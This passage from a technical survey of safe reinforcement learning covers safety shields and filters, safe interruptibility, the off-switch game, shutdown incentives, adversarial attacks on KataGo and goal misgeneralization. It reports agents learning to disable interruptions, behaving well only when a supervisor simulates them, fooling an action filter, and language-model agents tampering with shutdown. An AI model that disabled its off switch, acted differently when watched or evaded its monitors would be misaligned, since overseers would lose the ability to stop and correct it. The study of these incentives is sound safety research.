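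Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the policy a risk budget. Before taking an action with several possible outcomes, the policy must set a risk limit for each outcome. The average of these limits, weighted by the probability of each outcome, may not exceed the remaining budget. In the coin-toss example, the policy must allocate its 50% budget before the toss. It could allow certain disaster in the left room and no risk in the right, but not certain disaster in both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the budget is safe and that, under certain conditions, the best such policy achieves essentially as much reward as the best safe policy. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the policy here must set its future risk limits in advance, whereas Heck and colleagues'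 shields use only the history and the currently proposed action.

### Learning the model from data

All these calculations need probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. If an action has caused no failures in 10 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends up to 31%. After 20,000 trials without a failure, the interval still extends to about 0.02%.

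Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the shield for the worst-case probabilities within such intervals. The shield is safe for the real system if the intervals contain all the true values, which they ensure with a chosen level of confidence. In their simulations, shields built from simple estimates often broke the safety limit when data were scarce, while the robust shields met it. With small samples, however, the intervals can be so wide that no policy meets the limit, and engineers cannot build a shield with the robust method.

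The experiments used up to 20,000 samples from a simulator for each combination of state and action. Collecting that many on a real machine would mean trying the dangerous actions too. Even a large sample cannot prove that an unseen event is impossible, so the method also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, compute a safe set from recorded transitions, assuming that the transition probabilities are linear in a set of known features. They warn that the set must be certified on data independent of the data used to find it, because a search through many candidate sets tends to pick one that looks safe partly by luck. Their lists of safe actions have the same weakness as the four-step example. An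 action is on the list because a safe continuation exists, but a policy that picks freely from the list at every step may not follow that continuation.

A shield can also improve its model as the agent explores, but a strict shield blocks the actions it most needs data about. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploration. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) avoid needing a complete model by training a network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. The shield then looks more than one or two steps ahead, but it depends on the network's accuracy.

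### Whether filtering harms learning

Many researchers have expected filters to make policies worse. A filter keeps the agent away from parts of the environment, and Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent learn its task. A policy trained without a filter may also keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, making the machine jerk back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's.

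In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse another problem, which they call action aliasing. If the filter currently caps the vehicle's acceleration at 1 m/s², proposals of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² all become 1 and earn the same reward. If the best choice is 0.5, an algorithm that learns by making small changes to its proposals gets no sign that 4 is closer to it than 8.

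The harm from aliasing depends on where the filter sits in the training program. If the program treats the filter as part of the environment, a second network that predicts future reward can learn the filter's effect approximately. If the filter is the last layer of the policy itself, the program calculates exactly how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. For a proposal of 4 or 8, a small change has no effect on the executed action, so learning can stall. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same for both arrangements under mild assumptions, but they found that aliasing did more damage when the filter was inside the policy.

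A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the filter's correction, so that 8 gets a lower reward than 4. If the filter blocks only unsafe actions, this need not change which behavior is best, because a policy that proposes safe actions is not penalized.

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that filtering need not reduce a policy's eventual performance. They treat the machine and the filter together as a new environment in which every proposed action has a safe effect, so every policy is safe. This environment is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in such processes will find it here too. The filter never alters a safe action, so the best safe policy for the original machine also works unchanged in the new environment. The best filtered policy therefore performs as well as the best safe policy.

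The theorem has four main assumptions. First, the filter must be perfect, meaning it blocks every action that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set and no others. Second, training must always start inside that set. Third, the environment and the filter must not change over time. Fourth, rewards must be bounded. The cooling plants in the BCOOLER trials would not strictly meet the third assumption, because scale builds up in their heat exchangers.

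Real filters rarely meet the first condition. A vehicle filter that assumes wet-road braking in all weather can rule out the best way to drive on a dry road, and more training won't change that. The theorem also covers only the end of training, not how long it takes to get there. The two sides of the dispute are therefore compatible. An ideal filter does not lower the best achievable performance, an overcautious one can, and either can slow learning. In simulations, filters have often sped up learning by preventing wasteful crashes.

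The guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. If the filter corrects every dangerous action the policy proposes, the policy may not learn to stop proposing them, so a policy that performed perfectly with the filter may be unsafe without it.

### How quickly the calculation grows

The time needed to compute a shield for the drone grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows very quickly as drones and variables are added. One drone on a grid of 20 by 20 cells has 400 possible positions. Four drones have 400⁴, or about 26 billion, possible combinations of positions, before the model includes speed, wind or battery charge. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

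Reachability analysis on a grid has the same problem. With 100 values for each quantity, a grid covering the vehicle's gap and speed has 10,000 points, while a grid for a machine described by six quantities has a trillion. Oh and colleagues could not use exact reachability even for their simulated car, whose sensors report more than six quantities.

Leaving out details that do not affect safety helps if the engineers correctly judge which details those are. The other common solution is to train a neural network to approximate the safety value V. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, a filter that relied directly on such a network allowed some violations, while one that simulated each action and a complete stop allowed none. The filter for the humanoid robot in *FAITH* consists entirely of trained networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the optimality result holds for a perfect filter and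 is not guaranteed for the robot's learned one.

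## Theory: will a learning agent accept being stopped?

A policy that keeps learning while people supervise it also learns from their interventions. If each emergency stop reduces the agent's reward, training favours any behaviour that makes stops rarer, whether or not it is safer. This can happen even if the agent has no instinct for self-preservation.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for an outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

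In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated agent a way to disable an interruption. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. In a corridor leading to the goal, there is a 50% chance that an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can switch the interruption off by taking a short detour over a button. An interrupted episode scores about −100 and the detour loses only a few points, so the highest-scoring policy is to press the button. A2C, a standard learning algorithm, learned to do so, but another, Rainbow, did not.

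An agent can also have an incentive to cause its own shutdown, if it expects to lose points by running and shutdown ends both gains and losses. BCOOLER's energy-based reward is never positive, so a far-sighted learner that counted the reward after shutdown as zero would score best by shutting itself down.

### What safe interruptibility means

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. Designers choose a function I(s), which is 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and an interruption policy π_INT, such as stepping back from a cliff edge. They also choose θ, the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button. If π is the policy the agent would otherwise follow, its actual behaviour is

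θI·π_INT + (1 − θI)·π

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and

V(best policy) − V(π) → 0

as learning continues. V is the expected discounted reward from wherever the interrupted agent has got to, calculated as if no interruption will ever happen again. Interruptions may therefore change which states the agent visits, but not what it eventually learns to do. The warehouse robot should still learn to go outside, however often workers bring it back. Obedience at the moment of the press is a separate matter, which the designers build in through θ.

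### Why Q-learning ignores the button and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move one entry of the table towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

In Sarsa's target, a′ is the action the agent takes next. If an interruption forces that action, its low value enters the table. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

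In a small example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and an agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying in a state without interruptions, or 1 at every step by taking a route through a state with them. Without interruptions, the route is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions cost the agent a step's reward at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and stays, while Q-learning still converges to 2. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if the next action a′ in its target always comes from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forced a different action.

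As with a shield, the learning program must credit the action the agent carried out. In Leike and colleagues' test, Rainbow, which descends from Q-learning, ignored the interruptions only after they changed its code to credit actions this way.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an agent disables its off switch depends on the exact quantity its algorithm optimises. Over 15 training runs each, Q-learning and a modified Sarsa generally left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies, which judge a whole policy by its total reward, disabled it. Leike and colleagues had thought Q-learning behaved differently because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, but the modified Sarsa is not off-policy.

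An algorithm that ignores interruptions can also ignore a loss of control over its own actions. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone ignored this effect and drank the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor who simulates the policy first and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Q-learning earned less, but they argue that its behaviour is preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious.

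### What the proof assumes about exploration

The proof for Q-learning covers environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A button that always works can keep the agent from doing so. If workers turned the robot back at the door every time, it would never learn what reward it gets for carrying a box. So θ, the probability that the button works, can approach 1 during learning but must not reach it.

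The schedule θ = 1 − c/√n satisfies the proof's conditions, where θ is the probability that a press works, n is the number of times the agent has visited a state, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent has a one in ten chance of ignoring a press on its 100th visit and a one in a hundred chance on its 10,000th. Another valid schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps. With c = 1, the failure rate takes more than 10⁴³ steps to fall to one in a hundred. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start but slows exploration. No safety engineer would install an emergency stop designed to fail some of the time, so the proof does not cover real stop buttons in cases where they prevent exploration.

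Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ can rise faster and whether designers can easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible. These methods, which include A2C and the CPO algorithm for cost limits, adjust the policy directly. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes instead to move the interrupted agent into a simulation where it keeps collecting reward, so that its experience contains no loss. This requires a simulator good enough to stand in for the real task.

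### Several learners on one road

Making each agent safely interruptible on its own may not be enough when several learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their reward, but he does not dare brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, accepting a small penalty for the short gap. As a result, Adam is afraid to brake on a snowy road, even though his brake still works.

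El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the original definition with one for groups of agents, which requires that interruptions leave each learning update unchanged. Q-learning agents that observe everyone's actions meet this requirement if they still explore enough. Agents that see only their own actions do not, because they cannot tell an interruption of another agent from a change in the environment. They can meet it if a signal reports every interruption and they discard the data from those steps. The proofs use tables of values. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks for later work and warned that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push agents into.

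### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set learning aside and asked whether a fully rational agent would have any reason to leave its off switch working. Their agent aims to benefit a human but is unsure what the human values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

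Suppose the agent estimates a 0.7 probability that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −20.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who judges correctly | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |

Deferring beats acting by 6, the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

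Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring is then worth

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

This falls to 1, the value of acting at once, when e = 6/13, or about 46%. The agent can therefore gain from deferring to quite a poor judge, but the kind of error matters. A supervisor who approves everything never blocks an action, good or bad, so deferring is worth 1, the same as acting at once.

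### When deferring does not pay

The 46% threshold depends on how unsure the agent is. If it gives the action a 99% chance of being good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so an error rate above 2% makes acting the better choice. An agent that is certain the action is good gains nothing from deferring even to a perfect judge, and loses by deferring to anyone who makes mistakes. Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

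An overconfident agent may act when it should defer to a human. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20, and being stopped 0. The agent is 99% sure its action is good, but the true probability is 70%, and the human wrongly allows or stops the action 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 8.9, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 1 and deferring 5.7. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible, because that makes it less useful to the human.

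Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that the human's response will reveal what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that an agent with other sources of information could disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the available information as well as on calibration, meaning how well the agent's confidence matches the facts.

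The game also has no penalty for asking the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how a penalty for sending a message changes the best strategy. In the example above, asking even a perfect judge stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 6.

Timing matters more for machines, because an operator usually presses an emergency stop after the machine has started to do something wrong, whereas the human in the game decides before anything happens. If q is the probability that the stop comes early enough to prevent the harm, and the human otherwise judges perfectly, leaving the switch working is worth 1 + 6q. If every stop comes too late, q is 0 and leaving the switch working is no better than acting with it disabled.

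The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete files, and only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

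| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and approve on version 2.0, which yields an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Bypassing a perfectly rational user is therefore sometimes the best policy for both of them. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which, under the best policy, the assistant defers less often when the human has more information.

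*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent separate rewards for safety, including a penalty on any first move that permanently removes future options. Whether the agent accepts being switched off then no longer depends only on its estimate of what the human wants.

### Goals that favour staying on

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if it keeps running over what it expects if it is shut down will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad replies that a human's request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, and that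 an agent that cares about human preferences would not be indifferent to defying the request.

Cullen and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to resist being stopped by training agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long an episode lasts. Thorstad points out that this neutrality can make an agent miss out on reward. Suppose an episode ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary learner presses it to collect an extra coin, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

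### Policies that no longer learn

Most industrial policies are frozen. Engineers fix the weights after training and before installation, so interruptions in service cannot change the policy. Orseau and Armstrong note that designers can train an ordinary learner until it finds the best policy and then add the interruption rule. The resulting agent is safely interruptible without needing a button that sometimes fails.

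But freezing a policy also preserves whatever it learned earlier. The A2C policy that learned to press the button in Leike and colleagues' warehouse would keep pressing it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that some language-model agents, whose weights do not change during a task, have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish it. So interventions during training still matter. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool the neural network filtering its actions. They also warn that a policy can come to rely on a supervisor during training, as it can on a filter.

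A frozen policy can also meet a situation that its training did not cover. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with its training. They consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or move among states to which it can keep returning. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of those states produces an equally likely function. This new function favours staying on if the agent gives enough weight to the future. With nine such states, at most one in ten of these functions favours shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal probability because trained networks carry over what they learned in similar situations.

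How much this matters for an industrial controller depends largely on what it can command. A controller that sets only water temperatures and pump speeds cannot disable a hard-wired stop circuit, but it could still learn during training to avoid the conditions in which operators intervene. That is harmless if those conditions are dangerous, but not if the controller avoids intervention by making the operator afraid to intervene, as Bob's car does.

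The learning problem returns whenever engineers retrain a policy on its operating records, as the BCOOLER team did daily. The records then have to show which commands an operator or another system replaced, and with what. Deleting the interrupted periods is not always safe. If operators step in every time the plant enters a certain state, deleting those records makes the state look unreachable in the remaining data. BCOOLER predicted only fifteen minutes ahead, so it had little scope to plan around a shutdown hours later.

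## Simulation experiments: restrained and unrestrained policies compared

Researchers can safely run an unrestrained policy for comparison only in a simulator. Most use shared sets of tasks so that different groups can compare results.

### The test suites

OpenAI's Safety Gym relied on a software interface whose developers stopped updating it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on a maintained physics engine in *Safety-Gymnasium* and added robots, tasks and realistic camera images. In a typical task, a simulated car earns reward for driving to a series of goals and incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, hits a pillar or knocks over a fragile vase. Other tasks reward a walking robot for moving faster but limit its speed. Training on reward alone can therefore favor policies that incur costs.

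The same group at Peking University wrote *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a library with dozens of safe-learning algorithms. To check their code, they ran standard algorithms without cost limits and compared the results with those from two established libraries. With PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, a simulated four-legged robot earned an average reward of 4,296 in OmniSafe, 2,607 in Tianshou and 1,781 in Stable-Baselines3. On another robot, OmniSafe had the lowest reward, with 3,507 against 6,299 and 5,075. Because versions of the same algorithm can differ this much, a twofold difference between two methods from different papers may be due to code, settings or chance.

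### The same task with and without a filter

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs per method. In the goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a walled square with four pillars. In the circle task, which also has walls, the car earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle.

The experiments compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no cost limit, with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and with SAC behind two kinds of filter. One filter simulated each action followed by a complete stop, and it prevented every violation during training. With the other, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, there were still fewer violations than with unfiltered SAC or CPO. Unfiltered SAC had the most violations on the circle task, but they became rarer as training went on because each one ended the episode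 and cut off further reward.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had the most violations on the goal task, even though it was the only method with an explicit cost limit. This was partly because it learns slowly. The main comparison stopped after 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, and CPO needed far more to converge.

Filtering did not reduce the final reward. On the goal task, filtered and unfiltered SAC did about equally well. On the circle task, SAC with the stop-simulating filter learned faster than the other methods and finished with the highest reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving near the circle often ends at a wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes many attempts. In the goal task, the direct route is often clear, so the filter has less to prevent.

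*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) compared a shield with two cost-limited methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. The shield starts with a backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to be safe. It learns a statistical model of the machine from experience, and lets the policy act only if the model predicts that the backup could still return the machine to that region. The table gives results for five of the ten tasks, averaged over five runs. The first number is the reward and the second is the probability of staying safe at the end of training.

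| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart moving at a target speed | 30.7 / 1.000 | 152.0 / 0.980 | 171.0 / 0.811 |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill without hitting a wall behind it | 91.3 / 1.000 | −30.4 / 0.995 | 73.2 / 0.884 |
| Reach a target without hitting an obstacle | 22.9 / 1.000 | 15.3 / 0.939 | 34.2 / 0.000 |
| Reach a target on a road with a speed limit | 23.0 / 1.000 | 22.9 / 0.974 | 22.9 / 0.000 |
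| Hop forward without falling | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,005 / 0.976 | 624 / 0.000 |

How much reward is lost to safety depends on the task. The shielded policy earned less than a fifth of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the pole task but lost no reward on the road task. A policy that briefly exceeds the speed limit once in every episode has a safety probability of zero, though it might still satisfy a limit on average cost.

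The shield started with more information than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, because it had a working backup controller while they had to learn what was dangerous. But the shield allowed some violations early in training, before its model of the machine was accurate. At the end of training, the policy it protected was still unsafe without the shield.

In the hopping robot simulation, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but this score is misleading. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot standing and the learned policy did nothing. Goodall concludes that such a shield depends critically on the quality of the backup and on the size of the region within which the backup can keep the system. For machines that make and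 break contact with the ground, finding a large enough region is an open problem.

A shield that is optimal in theory can also be hard to train with. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, compared their shield with ProbShield, which makes the policy divide a risk budget among the possible outcomes of each action. Both shields had the exact transition probabilities. ProbShield's policy earned less reward on all four small tasks, for example 19.0 against 26.3 in a grid world with a safety target of 99%. It has to choose risk limits as well as actions, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

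### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

A filter can keep a policy's actions safe in three ways. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, such as a random safe action or the backup controller's choice. Projection swaps it for the closest safe action. Masking offers the policy only safe actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared all three using the same safe set, so that only the method of correction varied. They trained five algorithms, with ten runs each, to balance a pendulum and to hover a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

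The table shows the average reward of trained quadrotor policies for three of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better. Replacement here means a random safe action.

| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

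No filtered policy violated the safety rule. Without a filter, TD3 and the continuous version of PPO scored 0.95 and 0.94 on the paper's measure of violations and earned much less reward. The version of PPO with a fixed list of actions didn't violate the rule in these final tests even without a filter, and no filtered version in the table earned more reward. But all the unfiltered algorithms had violated the rule during training.

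Replacement did best on average across the five algorithms, which is surprising because a random safe action is unrelated to the one the policy proposed. Krasowski and colleagues attribute projection's weakness to its use of the closest safe action, which usually lies on the edge of what the filter permits and often leaves the quadrotor only a small range of safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink that range to almost nothing. With SAC, projection corrected about half of all actions, compared with only 5% for random replacement. Small rounding errors at the edge can also leave the projection calculation without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a suitable control barrier function or predictive controller.

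They also tested what the learning program should record after a correction. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the machine carried out. Doing so made little difference to SAC with replacement, but it gave much worse results with PPO, which assumes that its training data come from its own current policy. With a fixed list of actions and random replacement, PPO earned a reward of −0.13 and needed corrections in 2% of steps when the program credited the proposed action. When the program credited the executed action, the reward fell to −0.42 and the filter corrected 82% of steps. Crediting the proposed action and subtracting a fixed penalty for each correction was the most reliable choice.

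These rankings come from two small balancing tasks. Masking worked well when the agent chose from a list of actions, but for continuous actions Krasowski and colleagues had to approximate the safe range by a box centred on the full range. A better approximation might change the rankings.

### When a perfect score means little

In the quadrotor test, the random gusts came from the same bounded range assumed in the filter's design. A correct filter could not fail under those conditions, so the absence of violations confirms that the code matches the proof, but not that the assumptions fit a real quadrotor.

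Sample size matters when a shield allows some risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained each policy three times and estimated its safety from 15 test episodes at a time. Fifteen episodes without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 18%. Tests this small could reveal that the shields built on simple estimates were unsafe, but confidence in the robust shields has to come mostly from the proof.

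A safety rule may also require what an agent would do anyway to play well. Goodall and Belardinelli tested agents on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. Under one of their rules, the submarine had to avoid enemies, keep from running out of oxygen and surface only with a diver aboard. An unrestrained agent rarely broke this rule, because breaking it loses the game. Researchers cannot use such a task to learn what a restraint adds when safety and reward conflict.

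### Opponents trained to find failures

Ordinary tests find only the failures that happen to occur. Researchers can search harder by training a second policy that is rewarded for defeating the first. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) did this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The trained blocker never stood up properly, but it won most games by falling to the ground in a posture that made the runner stumble. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time, so the blocker had not been winning by physically obstructing it.

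*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although the opponent itself could be beaten by human amateurs. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The strategy also worked against other strong programs, and one of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned to win with it without computer help.

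KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new opponent against each improved program. The retrained KataGo lost 91% of games to its new opponent. After nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn, the defender still lost 81% to a new opponent. A program with a different type of neural network lost 78%. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

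The attacker in these experiments can play millions of games against a fixed copy of its victim, whereas the disturbances a cooling plant faces, such as weather and worn bearings, are not chosen to defeat its controller. Still, the results show that a policy with excellent average performance can have a large, repeatable weakness, and that fixing the known examples may not remove it. They matter most where other people gain from a policy's mistakes, as in trading or computer security.

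### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can also fail without an opponent if several goals would have earned the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

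In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it did not need.

More varied training helps, but the designers have to think of the variation first. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels removed most of the failures. In Oh and colleagues' goal task, the walls and pillars never moved, so the results do not show whether the unfiltered car had learned to avoid pillars or only those four places.

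A safety filter limits the harm that a policy with a wrong goal can do, but it does not correct the goal. An agent that runs past a coin it was meant to collect breaks no safety rule. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties can themselves produce a wrong goal if the agent learns to act safely and ignore its task.

### What verification can prove about a network

Engineers would have less need of a filter if they could prove that a network never chooses a dangerous action. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) produced such proofs for small networks in *Reluplex*. They tested their method on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones that used 45 networks to advise when to turn. Each network had 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, and took five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

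Each neuron in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once each neuron's state is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, so Reluplex handles many of them together and rules out most without checking each one. It proved properties such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that all is clear" for every input in a stated range. It also found a case where one network violated a required property. Some proofs took many hours, and Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

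Newer tools have verified image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually for the much narrower property that small changes to one image's pixels do not change its label. Each image needs a separate proof. Engineers also cannot easily write "a pedestrian is ahead" as a range of pixel values, so a rule about pedestrians has no precise form that a tool could check.

Proving a controller safe also requires a model of the machine, because safety depends on a long sequence of actions and their effects. Any errors in that model carry over into the proof, as they do with a filter. Replacing the neural network with a decision tree can make the proof easier. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural policies and proved that one such tree never loses a toy version of Pong. This works only where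 a tree of manageable size can perform as well as the network.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study what a network's internal activity represents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a policy from the wrong-goal experiments that had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner in training. They identified eleven channels, or groups of neurons, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in these channels, they could sometimes steer the simulated mouse elsewhere. Their control was partial because the network pursued different goals in different situations, and these channels accounted for only one of them.

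The difficulty grows with size. Anthropic's interpretability team has said that explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proven difficult, and has shifted its focus to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success translating a language model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

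Inspecting a neural network can therefore reveal particular faults, but it cannot yet establish that no others exist. A limit imposed from outside the network does not depend on finding every fault. For example, the proof behind Goodall's shield covers any neural network because it relies only on the backup controller and the accuracy of the learned model.

### What a simulator leaves out

The proofs and the simulations share many assumptions about physics. Goodall's shield assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds and that sensor noise follows a bell curve of known width. A camera dazzled by the sun or a sensor stuck at its last reading does not produce noise of this kind. Krasowski and colleagues note that a provably safe system would also need verified perception, with errors that stay within the assumed bounds.

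Engineers can compare a model with recordings from the real machine and widen its error margins until every recording fits, but this method covers only recorded conditions. Of the 620 papers Krasowski and colleagues found, 47 gave provable safety guarantees during learning, and only a handful of those included physical experiments.

People are harder to simulate than machines. Safety-Gymnasium includes moving objects called gremlins that the robot must avoid, but unlike people, gremlins do not misunderstand the robot or change their habits as they learn to trust it. Driving researchers often adopt a weaker rule called legal safety, which does not count an unavoidable collision caused by someone else as a violation, so a simulated car can be in crashes and still have no recorded violations.

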